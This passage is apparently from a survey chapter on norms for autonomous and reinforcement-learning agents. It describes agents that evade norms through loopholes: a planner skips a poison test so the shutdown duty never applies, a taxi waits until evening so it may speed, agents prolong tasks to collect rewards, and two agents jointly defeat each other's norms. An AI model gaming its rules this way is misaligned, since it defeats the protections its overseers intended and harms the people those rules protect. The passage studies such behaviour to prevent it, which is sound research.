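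The warehouse robot of Jones and Wray can do a small part of this. In one test, it must finish its patrol within 29 moves, but the shortest route that avoids people takes 30. When the robot can't find a plan that never enters an occupied square, it allows itself one violation and plans again, repeating this if necessary until a plan works. It took 3,913 reasoning steps, compared with 14,654 for a version that gave violations a high penalty from the start.

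The method keeps a hard norm mostly binding without leaving the robot stuck. It relies on knowing that the patrol matters more than the norm. The patrol robot has only one norm to relax, whereas the hospital robot would also have to decide whether to relax the corridor rule or the kitchen rule first.

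## Avoiding a norm instead of violating it: learning agents judged by argumentation

Most of the agents described so far lose points only for violating a norm that is in force, so they can also protect their score by preventing the norm from ever coming into force.

The disaster planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* can avoid its duty to shut off poisoned water, because the duty applies only if it tests the water. If it skips the test, it incurs no penalty for leaving the water on, but the patients drink the same water as they would if it had violated the duty. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the planner can still avoid it by skipping the test.

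In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) report an earlier finding that rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations can lead an agent to prolong its task. The agent technically also complies with a norm that isn't in force, so it can collect more rewards by taking longer. They therefore punish violations, which leaves the poison problem unsolved.

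### Harmless avoidance and evasion

Most ways of avoiding a norm are harmless. Someone who never borrows money never has a duty to repay it, and a careful driver avoids the duty to compensate a victim. In these cases nobody suffers the harm that the norm is meant to prevent, but when the disaster agent skips the test, the patients do.

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" only for evasion, in which an agent follows the formal rule but exploits a loophole to get around its purpose. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go out for walks. Someone who already had a dog, or who wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. Alcaraz doubts that a law could fairly stop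 people from adopting dogs just to go out, since it would also stop genuine dog lovers, but holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no right to a dog.

In another example, a version of the game Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so a learning agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues' agent is always permitted to eat blue ghosts. After training, it ate about 1.9 blue ghosts per game and only 0.05 orange ones. Eating the blue ghosts isn't evasion, because the permission has no condition for the agent to bring about.

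### From arguments to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. For each action in each state, it keeps an estimate of the total future reward, called a Q-value, and corrects the estimate as it gains experience.

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a judge that supervises the training, much as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio. The main example is a self-driving taxi whose stakeholders are the taxi company and the police. The designer writes the norms or extracts them from data with existing methods. Another algorithm, ARIA, can learn the exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour and represent them as arguments and attacks. In the taxi example, the designer supplies the arguments and attacks too.

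After each action, the system goes through five steps:

1. It turns the new state into facts. For instance, the taxi has stopped on a city road, and there is an almost empty car park nearby.
2. A model of each stakeholder, called an avatar, turns these facts into arguments about exceptions to each norm.
3. For each norm, the judge combines the avatars' arguments into one argumentation framework, which contains the norm itself as an argument, and computes the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie.
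4. If the norm is in the extension and the taxi hasn't complied, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.
5. The agent uses the sum of these verdicts to update a second set of Q-values, which estimate future violations instead of reward.

One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar attacks it with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, and taxis need to let customers in and out. The police avatar attacks that argument with another, that there is a car park nearby. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the norm is in the extension and the taxi receives −1. Without the car park, the taxi exception would defeat the norm, and the taxi would not be penalized for the same stop.

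When the trained agent chooses an action, it first discards all but those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a customer is waiting near the car park:

| Action | Expected reward | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

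The taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h. If violations were simply deducted from the reward, a large enough fare could outweigh them. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, agree that a strict order prevents this, but note that it fixes the same priorities in every context. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a car that puts avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They search for penalties that let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

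Alcaraz offers a variant with a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, the agent prefers an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 to one with no violations and a reward of 10.

After training, the taxi no longer needs the avatars, so the designer can remove them and keep the stakeholders' information private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied.

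### The taxi that waited for the evening

Alcaraz tested the strict and tolerant agents in a 10 × 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls, where the taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a building. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Speeding is excusable in the evening with a passenger on board, because the taxi then counts as late. Delivering the passenger earns 100 points, and each step deducts 1 point, or 0.5 at the higher speed. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes.

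In the basic version, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other two because it couldn't tell exactly when morning would end, and stepped back instead of collecting its passenger.

In the second version, the taxi loses no points for steps until it has a passenger, and it earns 45 points for collecting one at the parking spot. The taxi now reached the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by waiting until evening to collect its passenger, so that it could speed. Collection and delivery together earn 145 points, so it lost only 4.5 on the drive, which fits nine fast steps. At the legal speed, it would have lost 9 on the same drive. The judge did not count the speeding as a violation, because the exception for lateness had defeated the speed limit.

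In a third version, the system sometimes overrode that exception at random, to imitate a human operator, and the taxi learned to obey the limit when this happened. The fourth version had a short cut across one square of pavement. The tolerant agent, which could accept one violation, took the short cut and earned more, while the strict agent stayed on the road. (The thesis reads "stayed on the pavement", evidently a slip.) Alcaraz didn't compare either agent with an earlier system in this grid, so the tests show that the pipeline works but not that it works better than others.

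### Who defeated the norm?

To deal with cases like the waiting taxi, Alcaraz distinguishes exceptions that an agent brings about from those it merely encounters. Let D(s, a, s′, n) be −1 if norm n is defeated when action a leads from state s to s′, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a value Q_D, which in a world without chance satisfies

Q_D(s, a, n) = min(D(s, a, s′, n), max over a′ of Q_D(s′, a′, n)).

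This value is 0 if the agent can take action a and still keep the norm undefeated from then on, and −1 if it can't. The formula uses a minimum instead of a sum because a defeat can last for many steps, and a sum would penalize the agent for choosing a longer route.

An agent that takes action a in state s is responsible for the defeat of n if some other available action x would have been better in this respect:

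Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

If an obstacle blocks the road whatever the car does, every action has the value −1 and the car isn't responsible. If late trams may speed, a tram that makes itself late is responsible for the exception. The agent keeps a record of its responsibility for later steps.

This resembles a standard account of blame. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019), an agent is to blame for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome and, where information is imperfect, knew what that strategy was. Alcaraz has no separate condition about knowledge, although Q_D is at least the agent's own estimate.

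Responsibility alone doesn't amount to norm avoidance. An agent avoids a norm if it fails to do what the defeated norm requires and has neither of these excuses:

- Something external defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to the goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have defeated it.

(As printed, the definition demands both excuses. That would condemn a car for using the pavement when the road is blocked, which Alcaraz counts as correct.)

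The definition covers exceptions but not triggers, so it misses the agent that never tests the water. That agent hasn't defeated the duty to shut off the supply, because the duty never applied. But suppose the designer rewrites the duty as "shut off the water unless nobody has detected poison", which requires the same conduct. An agent that skips the test now keeps an exception in place that it could have removed, so it counts as responsible.

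### Four agents and six cases

Alcaraz compares an agent that only maximises reward with three that try to limit norm avoidance:

| Agent | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic (Lex) | Avoid violations; comply with norms it has itself defeated; maximise reward |
| Lexicographic compliant (Lex-C) | Avoid violations; comply with norms it has itself defeated; reach goals; comply with all norms; maximise reward |
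| Lexicographic opportunist (Lex-O) | The same as Lex-C, but with an excuse for the second priority |

Lex-O has an excuse if it earlier took a path that was the best way to reach one of its goals, minimised violations, and left it able to comply with the norms it had defeated.

The six test cases are tiny environments with one norm and no chance events:

| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
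|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The same, with a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has taken too little from a shared pool | Take the full amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The same, but the agent can take less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
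| 5. A tram may speed only if late, and can wait for extra passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The same at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a goal | Wait, obey the limit, and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Lex fails case 2 because the obstacle, not the car, defeated the norm, so Lex chooses between the pavement and the detour on reward alone. Lex-C takes the detour because it prefers the most compliant way of reaching its goal. In case 4, Lex-C shares its energy but then refuses to buy any because it caused the shortage itself. Lex-O buys energy because sharing served one of its own goals.

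Alcaraz also decided what counts as correct, using the criteria that the definition is based on. Lex-O's perfect score therefore shows that it implements those criteria, but not whether people would agree with them. The thesis doesn't report how these agents behave in the taxi grid.

### Can behaviour show who is evading?

The two tram cases show that whether the tram is avoiding the norm depends on which goals the designer lists. In case 5, extra passengers only add reward, so a tram that waits for them and then speeds is avoiding the norm. In case 6, serving them is a goal. If the designer of case 5 also listed it as a goal, Lex-O would wait and then speed to arrive on time, and the same behaviour would be excused. Alcaraz acknowledges that case 4 is debatable, and suggests that anyone who thinks the agent shouldn't buy energy after sharing can use Lex-C.

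Lex-O's excuse also doesn't depend on which goal motivated the agent. An agent that shares energy with its neighbours only so that it may buy more gets the same excuse as a generous one. Alcaraz answers that artificial agents, unlike people, can't have insincere or instrumental intentions. But the waiting taxi can exploit a loophole without insincere intentions, as long as it is rewarded for speeding.

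A designer could instead retrain the agent without the norm and compare its behaviour. Without a speed limit, the taxi would gain nothing by waiting for the evening, so the limit explains the wait. The tram in case 5 is harder to judge. It would presumably wait for extra passengers and then drive just as fast even if there were no limit, so by this test it isn't evading the limit, even though it hardly respects it.

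The definition of responsibility is strict because it depends only on whether the agent had an alternative, however bad that alternative was. A tram that waits for someone who has collapsed on the platform is as responsible for being late as one that waits for fares. A taxi that collects a passenger in the evening is responsible for the exception to the speed limit even if the customer has only just called, because it could have left the customer waiting. Where outcomes are uncertain, even a tiny increase in the chance of a defeat makes the agent fully responsible. Alcaraz suggests trying other definitions, including ones closer to the law, and studying agents' intentions directly.

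Lex-O's excuse, however, seems too generous as printed. It isn't tied to a particular norm, and the agent keeps it once earned. An ordinary first step towards a goal appears to be enough to earn it, and the agent could then defeat a norm on purpose whenever that helped it reach a goal. The test cases are too short to reveal the problem.

People who enforce norms can usually observe only behaviour. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate monitoring what agents visibly do from assessing the type of disobedience. In their design, trolls receive a sanction and have no influence on reform. Another type of disobedience also receives a sanction, but it counts as a sign that the norm may need reform. An institution needs some evidence of the agent's reasons to tell the two types apart.

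π-NoCCHIO provides little evidence of this kind, although it is built on arguments. The avatars argue about whether a norm applies, never about why the taxi did what it did. An agent that chose its plans by argumentation, like that of Shams and colleagues, could at least name the goal for which it brought about an exception.

Agents could also evade norms together. Alcaraz notes that two agents might each defeat the norm that restricts the other. Each could then point to an external cause, and under the definition neither would be responsible for the exception it uses.
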